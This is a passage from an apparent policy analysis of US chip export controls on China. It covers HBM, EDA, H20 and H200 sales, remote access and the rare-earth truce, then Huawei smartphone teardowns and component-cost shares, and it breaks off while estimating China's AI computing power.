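The remaining gap is that US allies restrict chipmaking machines and servicing less tightly than the United States does. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to bring their restrictions up to the American level. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). China also seems to regard the machines as a weak point. In the state newspaper Global Times (2026), the telecom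 analyst Xiang Ligang named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

### Memory, and dies ordered under another name

The December 2024 rules also restricted HBM stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit. Even an older type that moves 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres has about twice the permitted bandwidth per square millimetre.

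Because of the foreign direct product rule, the HBM restriction applied to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron. It covered HBM sold as a separate part. Memory packaged with a processor fell under the rules for the processor, so an H20 could still enter China with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

Some of the December controls took effect only on 31 December, and rumours of the rule had circulated for months, which gave Huawei time to add to its stockpile. SMIC could make a worse version of the logic dies that Huawei had lost access to in 2020, but no Chinese company was yet making HBM in quantity. Chinese officials appear to have recognised this gap, as they reportedly asked Washington in August 2025 to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal.

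Huawei had meanwhile regained access to TSMC's manufacturing. In October 2024, analysts found a die made by TSMC in a Huawei Ascend processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a die it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. TSMC apparently did not know who the real customer was.

BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A fab must now presume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nm or finer is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the fab or an approved packaging firm confirms that the finished chip is small enough, in most cases under 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 BIS closed the second option to designers that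 are located in China or have a Chinese parent company, according to the National Law Review (2026). A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make even a modest processor on an advanced process may therefore need approval first. This also affects designers of phone and car chips who have no connection with AI.

### Six weeks without American design software

In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the three leading suppliers of chip design (EDA) software, requiring a licence for sales to China. Until then the main restriction had applied only to software for the newest transistor type. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop selling and to take no new orders. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, and all three companies restored their Chinese customers' access.

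China had accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue in its previous financial year and about 12% of Cadence's, so both suppliers had a lot to lose. Chinese designers could keep using software they had already installed but lost support and updates. An advanced chip usually takes more than a year to design, so a project could absorb a six-week delay. The ban was too short to show whether Chinese software could have replaced the American products. A longer ban would have been harder to manage because engineers rely on the software to follow each fab's manufacturing rules, which change whenever the manufacturing process changes.

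### Stop-and-go sales of the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese officials then summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million.

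Nvidia's H200, which has over six times the H20's TPP, followed a similar course. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second qualify. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both conditions, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not.

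Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several other conditions the exporter must meet. Sales to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, or reduce the manufacturing capacity available to those customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they enter the United States for this test, and the government collects a 25% tariff when they do.

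US officials approved far more chips than China let in. They approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures cited in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal". China began admitting small numbers in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

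Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had left further sales out of its forecast. There was still no word of a restart on 3 December, when The Korea Times described the decision again.

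Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending China's approval to import them. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 90,000 chips at an illustrative price of $27,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

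The halt is poor evidence that China no longer needs the H200. The Express Tribune reports that Chinese companies face growing demand for AI computing power, and that several large internet firms had each taken about 10,000 of the chips in the months before the halt. The Chinese government limited imports to reduce dependence on American technology, which suggests it expected companies to buy many more if allowed. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in Global Times, thinks companies that had planned to run models on the H200 will have to change their plans. Another analyst quoted there, Chen Jing, says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already do much of this work. Both could be right if the Chinese chips are good enough but in short supply.

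Americans disagree about whether selling these chips makes China more or less dependent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology, while a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, replies that China will build its own chip industry either way and that sales only help China in the meantime. China's import limits in 2025 and 2026 count against Huang's argument, since China turned down much of what Nvidia was allowed to sell. But Chinese officials might have been less determined to do without American chips if the United States had never restricted their sale.

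### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and sending its programs and data over the internet. This was usually legal. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes earlier BIS guidance that a company providing computing power does not export anything to the customer.

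On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced an interim final rule to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips, which took effect when it was published four days later. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as Chinese.

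An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The TPP limit of 12 million therefore allows about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. A training cluster of 30,000 H100s has a TPP of about 475 million, some 40 times the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company known for low training costs, trained its 2024 V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which still exceeds the limit by a factor of 2.7. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that an abandoned rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

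The rule counts data centres together if they share work as a single system, so a company cannot stay under the limit by training one model on 700 chips in each of 20 linked buildings. It could perhaps rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected buildings, but these would be of little use for training a large model, though they could run a finished one for users. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and video apps.

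The supplier has to ask who the data centre's customers are. In the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves it, BIS will presume the supplier knew, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also applies when a permitted customer uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. It covers chips already installed as well. A data centre that was serving Chinese customers above the limit has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

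A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales every month, but they must still comply with the limit on Chinese customers.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of it, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had earlier supported that would give the agency explicit power over rented computing. BIS can more easily defend requiring a licence to ship a chip to a data centre, which is an ordinary export control, than telling a Malaysian company what it may do with chips it already owns.

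Analysts expect the rule to have a large effect, which suggests that Chinese companies had come to rely on rented chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, although Kress expected other customers to take the chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences. In that scenario, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 is 12 times what Chinese firms can use, instead of six times. If the American total stays the same, closing these three channels halves the computing power available to Chinese firms.

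### Rare earths and the measures Washington suspended

China has answered American restrictions with controls of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for car motors, weapons and electronics. It has a similar position in several lesser-known materials. The table draws on *Chained to China*, in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, matched Chinese controls with the American measures it believes prompted them.

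| American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | licences for graphite, October 2023 |
| HBM and tool controls, December 2024 | ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, December 2024 |
| Tariffs, February 2025 | licences for some tungsten, indium and other metal products, February 2025 |
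| Tariffs, April 2025 | licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 |

China's responses to the chip controls did not lead Washington to withdraw them. The licences China required for rare-earth exports from April 2025 had much more effect, because carmakers held small stocks of magnets and had few other suppliers. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week that May. The US government restricted EDA software the same month, while accusing China of holding up rare-earth shipments, and lifted the restriction once the two sides agreed on terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that allowing H20 sales to China again was also part of the agreement on magnets.

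The same thing happened again that autumn, on a larger scale. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that holdings are added together, so stakes of 30% and 20% held by two listed companies are enough. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with a different name.

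Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its controls. It also claimed jurisdiction over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths account for at least 0.1% of their value. Reuters' *As Trump reins in China tech curbs* (2026) traces this idea to the American foreign direct product rule. China also planned to review applications case by case if the rare earths were for making advanced chips or the machines that produce them. This would have affected the suppliers that Washington relies on to restrict China.

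Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. The two governments then extended the truce by two months, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. China also suspended its trade blacklist measures on 11 American companies for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

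The United States and its allies also depend on China for some ordinary chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips for cars and sends about 70% of them to China for packaging. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia in September 2025, around the time the Affiliates Rule would have brought the company under American restrictions through its owner. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of stoppages. The chips sell for a few cents and need no advanced machines to make, but carmakers could not replace them quickly because they have to test and approve each new part before using it.

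Rare earths are in some ways easier to replace than lithography machines, since other countries have the ore and know how to refine it, but replacing them still takes years. Japan began looking for other sources after China cut off its supply in 2010, and USCC reports that Japan's dependence on China has since fallen from over 90% to 60%. A magnet shortage also does damage sooner, because a car factory can run out within weeks, while a Chinese fab can keep using its foreign machines for years. This gives China the advantage in a short dispute, even if its own dependence would hurt it more in the long run.

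Washington has been selective about what it gives up for rare earths. It dropped the EDA restriction within weeks and suspended the Affiliates Rule before many companies had felt its effects. Reuters found that BIS added 131 China-related organisations to the Entity List in 2025, about half as many as in 2024. The H200 is the main exception, though Nvidia had also lobbied for months to be allowed to sell it. The controls on HBM and on machines for advanced fabs stayed in place, despite China's interest in having them relaxed.

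The remote-access rule shows that the truce does not prevent new restrictions either. BIS issued it a few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and on 23 November it added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the Entity List, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. According to National Herald's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia return offers China a possible opening*, the ministry had announced none by late November, and the two presidents were expected to meet again in December.

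## Which parts of a Chinese smartphone still come from abroad?

US restrictions have changed Huawei's phones far more than those of other Chinese brands. SMIC now makes the processors in Huawei's flagships, and Chinese suppliers accounted for 57% of the component cost of two recent models. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor can still buy from foreign suppliers, and their best phones run on processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Most of the public evidence on who supplies the parts comes from teardowns, in which analysts take a phone apart and identify who made each component.

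### How a teardown identifies a part

To identify a chip, analysts start with the markings on its package, the protective case around the die. The markings usually include a part number, which may differ from the chip's public name. The main chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max is marked Hi36D0-GFCV100, which TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026) matches to the Kirin 9030 Pro.

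The company named on the package may not have made the silicon inside, so analysts also open the package and photograph the die. Each design arranges its processor cores, graphics and memory differently, so analysts can identify it by its layout. The layout also shows how much a company has changed its design since its last chip. HWSW's *Lassan, de biztosan haladhat a Huawei a saját chipjeivel* reports that TechInsights found the Kirin 9020 in the Mate 70 Pro+ closely resembled the earlier Kirin 9010.

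To identify the fab that made a chip, analysts cut through the die and measure its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. Before TechInsights did this with the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, observers had guessed that the chip used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of SMIC's existing 7 nm process. The measurements in TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) pointed to N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm technology. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached the same conclusion in their own laboratory. A second result is valuable because Huawei and SMIC rarely confirm such details. ARY News' *Huawei Mate 80 series uses improved China-made chip* (2025) reported that China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, a trade blacklist, in October 2025.

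Analysts can identify a phone's parts with more certainty than they can estimate what the parts cost. Huawei does not publish what it pays, so analysts assign each part a likely price and add these up. TechInsights' *Huawei Pura 90 Pro Quickturn Teardown* (2026) bases its first estimate on past prices of the same or similar parts and warns that the numbers may change.

A teardown does not reveal the foreign machines and software used to design and make a die, and licensed designs are easy to overlook too. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* lists the Kirin 9030 Pro's nine processor cores as ARMv8, which means they use an instruction set (the basic commands a processor understands) developed by Arm. An analyst who sorts parts by supplier would still count the whole chip as Chinese.

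A foreign part may also be old stock. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei and the teardown firm Fomalhaut took apart Huawei's Mate 40E, which went on sale in March 2021, and found chips from the American firms Qualcomm and Qorvo. Fomalhaut's director thought Huawei had possibly bought them before the sanctions, according to KrASIA, which republished the article. American parts made up 5.2% of the phone's component cost, twice the share in the Mate 30 of 2019. (Fomalhaut had earlier found no American parts at all in a Mate 30, so results can differ even when the same firm does the work.)

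### The phone, part by part

The table lists the main parts of a high-end phone. The column of Chinese alternatives shows what a Chinese company could buy or make, not what every brand uses.

| Part | Foreign suppliers | Chinese alternative | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Qualcomm and MediaTek, with TSMC as the fab | Huawei's Kirin, with SMIC as the fab | several years in speed; short supply |
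| Modem | Qualcomm, MediaTek | Huawei's, inside the Kirin | no 5G on some phones sold abroad |
| Working memory (DRAM) | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | CXMT | some Mate 80 phones contain Samsung memory |
| Storage (NAND flash) | Samsung, SK Hynix | YMTC | the basic Pura 80 has South Korean storage |
| Radio filters and amplifiers | Qualcomm, Qorvo, Skyworks, Broadcom | HiSilicon, Maxscend | probably high-frequency filters |
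| Power chips | Qualcomm, Texas Instruments | HiSilicon | unclear |
| Camera sensors | Sony, Samsung | OmniVision, SmartSens | unclear for the newest flagships |
| Display | Samsung, LG | BOE | small |
| Operating system | Google's Android | Huawei's HarmonyOS | fewer users and apps, mainly a problem abroad |

Huawei's processors are good enough for an expensive phone but well behind the best foreign ones. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis finding that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as a three-year-old Android flagship when it came out in late 2025. Its successor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went into the Mate 90 Pro Max in October 2026. Mynet's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max Geekbench'te göründü* reports that the newer chip scored between Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 of 2021 and the Gen 2 that followed in Geekbench, a general test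 of processor speed. This puts it roughly four to five years behind Qualcomm's chips.

The new chip does better in games. In tests described in *Kirin возвращается в большую игру* (2026), the Mate 90 Pro Max ran Genshin Impact at its maximum frame rate on about 4.2 watts and was more efficient than some phones with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. But the comparison depends on each phone's resolution and settings, so it is weaker evidence about the processor itself than Geekbench is.

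Huawei achieved this improvement partly by stacking two dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. Most of the circuits that do the calculations in the fastest core sit on the upper die, with their cache (a small, fast memory) directly below them. This layout shortens the distance signals travel, which should reduce delays and let the chip run at a lower voltage. Geekerwan attributed the upper die to SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one to the older N+2. Bùi notes in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that neither company has confirmed this.

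The drawback of stacking is that each processor needs more silicon. Huawei's Richard Yu said before the launch that advanced chipmaking capacity in China remained very limited and that the company's Ascend AI chips drew on the same capacity, according to The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*. Huawei uses the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive models. The Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro have the simpler Kirin 9030 and 9035, according to Chu (2026) in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*.

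The modem connects the phone to the mobile network. Huawei builds its own into the Kirin 9030 Pro processor, and it supports an enhanced version of 5G, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025). In 2021, Huawei's main phones used Qualcomm processors limited to 4G. Its phones for foreign buyers can still lack 5G, as did the €1,400 Pura 80 Ultra that Masiero reviewed in *华为 Pura 80 Ultra 智能手机评测*.

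#### Memory from several suppliers

Memory suppliers vary from model to model. The Mate 60 Pro of 2023 had storage from SK Hynix, while the Pura 70 Ultra of 2024 appeared to use only YMTC storage, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei's flagship Pura 70 smartphone has highest ratio yet of China-made components*. A teardown by the repair company iFixit and the consultancy TechSearch, reported by the Taipei Times (2024), found that the Pura 70 Pro still had working memory from SK Hynix.

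By 2025, Huawei's phones used more Chinese memory, but some still relied on foreign chips. Nikkei and Fomalhaut found that Huawei had switched to CXMT for working memory and YMTC for storage in the high-end phones they examined. TechInsights found in its *Huawei Pura 80 Teardown* that the basic Pura 80, released in June 2025, had Chinese working memory, but its storage and the chip that controls it were South Korean. A cheaper model could therefore contain more foreign memory than a more expensive one in the same range.

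Two phones of the same model can have memory from different suppliers. SemiAnalysis found Samsung's LPDDR5X, a fast type of working memory, with the Kirin 9030 Pro, and also found memory from the Chinese company CXMT in versions with 16 gigabytes, Tom's Hardware reports. The processor itself is fully Chinese-made, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026), but that does not show where the memory, which Huawei mounts on top of the processor, came from.

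The Samsung memory cannot be stock from before the US ban, because Samsung announced its first LPDDR5X in November 2021, more than a year after the August 2020 rule restricted sales of such chips to Huawei. Huawei may have bought it through resellers or in a sale licensed by the US, and examining the chip would not show which.

#### Radio, power and cameras

There is much less public evidence about who supplies the radio and power parts. In the Mate 40E, Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon supplied the antenna switch and one of the power control chips, but the 4G radio chip came from Qorvo. TechInsights was still analysing the Mate 80 Pro Max's radio system and power management in December 2025, and did not name their suppliers in its public account. A working 5G phone shows that Huawei can get these parts, but they could still come from abroad.

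Filters are the most likely weak point. A phone needs many of them to isolate each signal from those on neighbouring frequencies. Chinese companies such as Maxscend make filters, but Broadcom and Qorvo have long led in the most demanding high-frequency types. ZTE lost access to American radio parts of this kind in 2018.

Huawei kept its supply of camera sensors partly by switching from one foreign supplier to another. According to Yuan's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro teardown reveals 47% Chinese parts in phone*, the Mate 60 Pro had a Samsung sensor where the Mate 40 Pro had a Sony one. Between the two models, the Japanese share of component cost fell from 19% to 1%, while the South Korean share rose by five percentage points to 36%. Buying from Samsung did little to protect Huawei, because Washington can restrict South Korean firms as well. Chinese sensor makers such as OmniVision and SmartSens would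 offer more protection if their products match what Huawei needs. The choice of supplier also matters commercially, since TechInsights found that camera hardware was the largest cost category in the Pura 80.

#### Displays and software

Displays are the clearest success for Chinese suppliers. Huawei replaced OLED screens from Samsung and LG with ones from BOE. In 2021 one industry analyst thought BOE was about two years behind Samsung, and in 2023 Fomalhaut's chief executive still questioned whether BOE could make enough screens if Huawei's sales recovered. By late 2025 Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max had a display with two light-emitting layers, which TechInsights called a first for a mass-market flagship. But BOE's factories may still need foreign equipment. The vacuum evaporation machines used to make OLED screens were on the 2018 list of technologies that China had to import.

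HarmonyOS has removed Huawei's need for Android in China. The Mate 70, released in 2024, was the first Huawei phone to launch with a version of HarmonyOS that was not based on Android. According to 林's *解码Mate90的“发布即开售*, the two newest versions ran on more than 90 million devices and offered over 450,000 apps and services by October 2026, whereas Android and Apple's iOS run on billions of devices. Apps written for another system have to run through a translation layer, which uses extra power. Abroad, Huawei still sells phones with an Android-based system, and the Pura 80 Ultra that Masiero reviewed could run Google's services only through a workaround.

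### Huawei's flagships since 2020

The next table covers selected Huawei phones. The domestic share is the percentage of estimated component cost supplied by Chinese firms, as published by Nikkei and Fomalhaut. A dash means the teardowns discussed here give no figure.

| Phone | Processor and fab | Memory makers found | Domestic share by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 40 Pro, 2020 | Kirin 9000, TSMC | – | 29% |
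| Mate 40E, 2021 | Kirin 990E, TSMC | – | 57% |
| Mate 60 Pro, 2023 | Kirin 9000S, SMIC | SK Hynix | 47% |
| Pura 70 Pro, 2024 | Kirin 9010, SMIC | SK Hynix | – |
| Mate 70 Pro, 2024 | Kirin 9020, SMIC | CXMT, YMTC | 57% |
| Pura 80 Pro, 2025 | Kirin 9020, SMIC | CXMT, YMTC | 57% |
| Mate 80 Pro Max, 2025 | Kirin 9030 Pro, SMIC | Samsung, CXMT | – |
| Mate 90 Pro Max, 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro, probably SMIC | – | – |

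The often-quoted figure of "nearly 60%" is the 57% for the Mate 70 Pro and Pura 80 Pro, the two phones that Nikkei took apart. It can easily be mistaken for a figure for the Mate 80, because Nikkei published it in December 2025, shortly after that phone went on sale, and Li's *Huawei raises Chinese-made components to 60% in flagship smartphones* refers to Huawei's latest premium phones.

For this figure, Fomalhaut estimated what each component cost, and Nikkei added up the costs by the supplier's country or region. According to KrASIA, the Pura 80 Pro's parts cost about $380, so the Chinese ones came to about $217. BOE's display alone cost more than $64.

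Nikkei's estimates of the Chinese share in older Huawei phones are inconsistent. Its 2025 report compares the 57% with 19% for a similarly priced Huawei phone from 2020 and 32% for one from 2023, but its 2023 teardown gave 29% for the Mate 40 Pro and 47% for the Mate 60 Pro. Nikkei may have used other models for the later comparison or changed how it assigns parts to countries. Either way, the Chinese share rose after 2023, by 10 to 25 percentage points depending on which earlier figure is used.

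Other figures are even less well supported. In 2024 Chinese media reported that Fomalhaut had found the Pura 70 to be more than 90% Chinese, but its chief executive told the South China Morning Post that Fomalhaut had not even received the phone (*Japanese researcher denies conducting teardown analysis of Huawei Pura 70 smartphone*).

### Why the share of cost misleads

The Chinese share of a phone's component cost can be a misleading measure of dependence. Chinese parts made up 56.6% of the component cost of Huawei's Mate 40E in 2021 and almost exactly the same share of the Pura 80 Pro's in 2025. Yet Huawei became much less dependent on foreign factories over those four years. TSMC had made the Mate 40E's processor, and Huawei could not order any more of them. In 2025 SMIC was making Huawei's processors and Chinese firms were supplying memory.

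Two things help explain this. Nikkei appears to have counted the Mate 40E's processor as Chinese because HiSilicon designed it, so moving production from Taiwan to China would not have changed the figure. Displays also became cheaper. BOE's screen made up nearly 30% of the Mate 40E's $367 component cost, or around $105, compared with a little over $64 in 2025. When a Chinese part gets cheaper, the domestic share falls if nothing else changes.

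Rising memory prices can change the figure just as much, even if Huawei keeps the same suppliers. Yu said in September 2026 that higher memory prices had added an average of $200 to the cost of each Huawei phone. A $200 increase in the cost of the Pura 80 Pro's memory would raise the domestic share from 57% to 72% if all of that memory is Chinese, or lower it to 37% if all of it is South Korean.

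Cost is also a poor guide to what happens after a supply cut. Suppose a phone has $400 of parts, of which $240, or 60%, are Chinese. If the maker of a $4 foreign radio filter stops selling it and no other filter fits, the factory can't finish any more phones once its stock runs out, even though it can still buy 99% of the parts by value. If the factory instead loses a $100 foreign display and BOE sells a good substitute at the same price, production can resume once engineers have adapted and tested the phone, and the domestic share rises to 85%.

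A company that can't get a part might still be able to sell the phone by giving up a feature. Huawei could redesign its radio circuits around a worse filter or leave out some frequencies, and it did sell phones without 5G in 2021. Such compromises make the phone worse, and how much worse can't be judged from the price of the missing part.

Counting parts does not solve the problem either. TechInsights attributed 22 components on the main board of the Pura 70 Pro Plus to Chinese manufacturers and three to foreign ones, not counting 52 others, but this count gives a cheap switch the same weight as a processor.

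### Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor

Huawei's parts list is a poor guide to those of other Chinese brands, which can choose parts on price and quality. Oppo's Find X10 Pro Max of 2026, for example, has a 2 nm MediaTek processor. In 2025 Xiaomi and Honor put Qualcomm's newest processor in their flagships, and Vivo used MediaTek's. These companies can also buy camera sensors from Sony and memory from Samsung, and they can buy displays from China's BOE when those suit them better. They have less reason than Huawei to accept a weaker Chinese part, unless they expect the US government to restrict them too.

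Xiaomi launched a processor it designed itself, the Xring O1, in May 2025. TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process, which no Chinese fab can match. Designing its own chip makes Xiaomi less dependent on Qualcomm but not on Taiwan, a position similar to Huawei's before 2020. The Xring O1 has about 19 billion transistors, too few for it to be treated as an AI chip under the US rule of January 2025. BIS has since removed that exemption for Chinese-owned designers, as the National Law Review reported, so Xiaomi may need American approval to have its next advanced processor made.

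These brands matter more than Huawei for any estimate of China as a whole. Huawei had 22.6% of China's phone market in the second quarter of 2026 and Apple had 18.1%, according to IDC figures cited in *华为Mate 90系列全系搭载旗舰τ芯片 麒麟迎来更大规模商用验证* (王, 2026). Other companies, nearly all of them Chinese, sold the remaining 59%. If their phones were 30% Chinese by component cost, as the Mate 30 was in 2019, and Huawei's were 57% Chinese, the average Chinese-brand phone sold in China would be about 37% Chinese. The figure may well be higher, because BOE and the Chinese memory makers have improved since 2019. The Chinese share also probably differs between Huawei's flagships and its cheaper phones.

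The average is rising as Huawei gains customers. From January to August 2026, its shipments in China grew by 13% while the whole market shrank by 7%. But the other Chinese brands would struggle to follow Huawei at short notice. If every Chinese brand needed Chinese-made processors, their phones sold in China alone would need about 3.6 times as many as Huawei's do, and Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor sell many more phones abroad. SMIC already struggles to make enough for Huawei.

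## How much of China's AI computing power still depends on foreign chips?

Foreign chips supplied about two thirds of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025, counting the chips they rented abroad. Most of the remaining third came from Huawei's Ascend chips, which contained foreign memory and often foreign logic dies as well. These figures are rough, because nobody publishes counts of the chips that smugglers bring into China or that Chinese companies rent abroad.

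The most complete public breakdown is in the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up chips from each source in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an Nvidia H100. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100 and a B200 as about 2.3.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
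|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | sales figures of Nvidia and AMD |
| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | court cases, press investigations, modelling |
| Foreign chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | reports on single data centres, modelling |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | company reports |
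| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

China's total, including rented chips, is about 14% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Foreign chips make up about half of the total inside China, which excludes the rented chips.

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing power Chinese companies would need for the AI work they do, and also gets about 2.8 million. The match is only weak evidence that the figure is right, because the author admits to a good deal of guesswork and two estimates with ranges this wide can agree by luck.

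### Legal purchases and market shares

Chinese companies' largest legal purchase was about 1.5 million H20s, bought for almost $18 billion before the ban of April 2025. They had earlier bought about 435,000 of the older A100, A800 and H800 chips. The H20s make up more than three quarters of the legally bought chips but less than half of their total computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

This greatly understates the H20s' value for running finished models, because they have fast memory. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this purpose. Legal purchases would probably be the largest of the four sources if measured by memory speed.

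Legal sales since then have been small by comparison. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in the quarter to October 2026 were worth about 90,000 chips, which would add a fifth to the legal total.

Chinese suppliers are quickly gaining market share. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, Reuters) gives figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026, and *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* (The Decoder) gives IDC's figures for 2025. An accelerator here is any specialised chip for training or running AI models in a data centre.

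| Accelerators shipped in China | 2025 | Share | Jan–Jun 2026 | Share |
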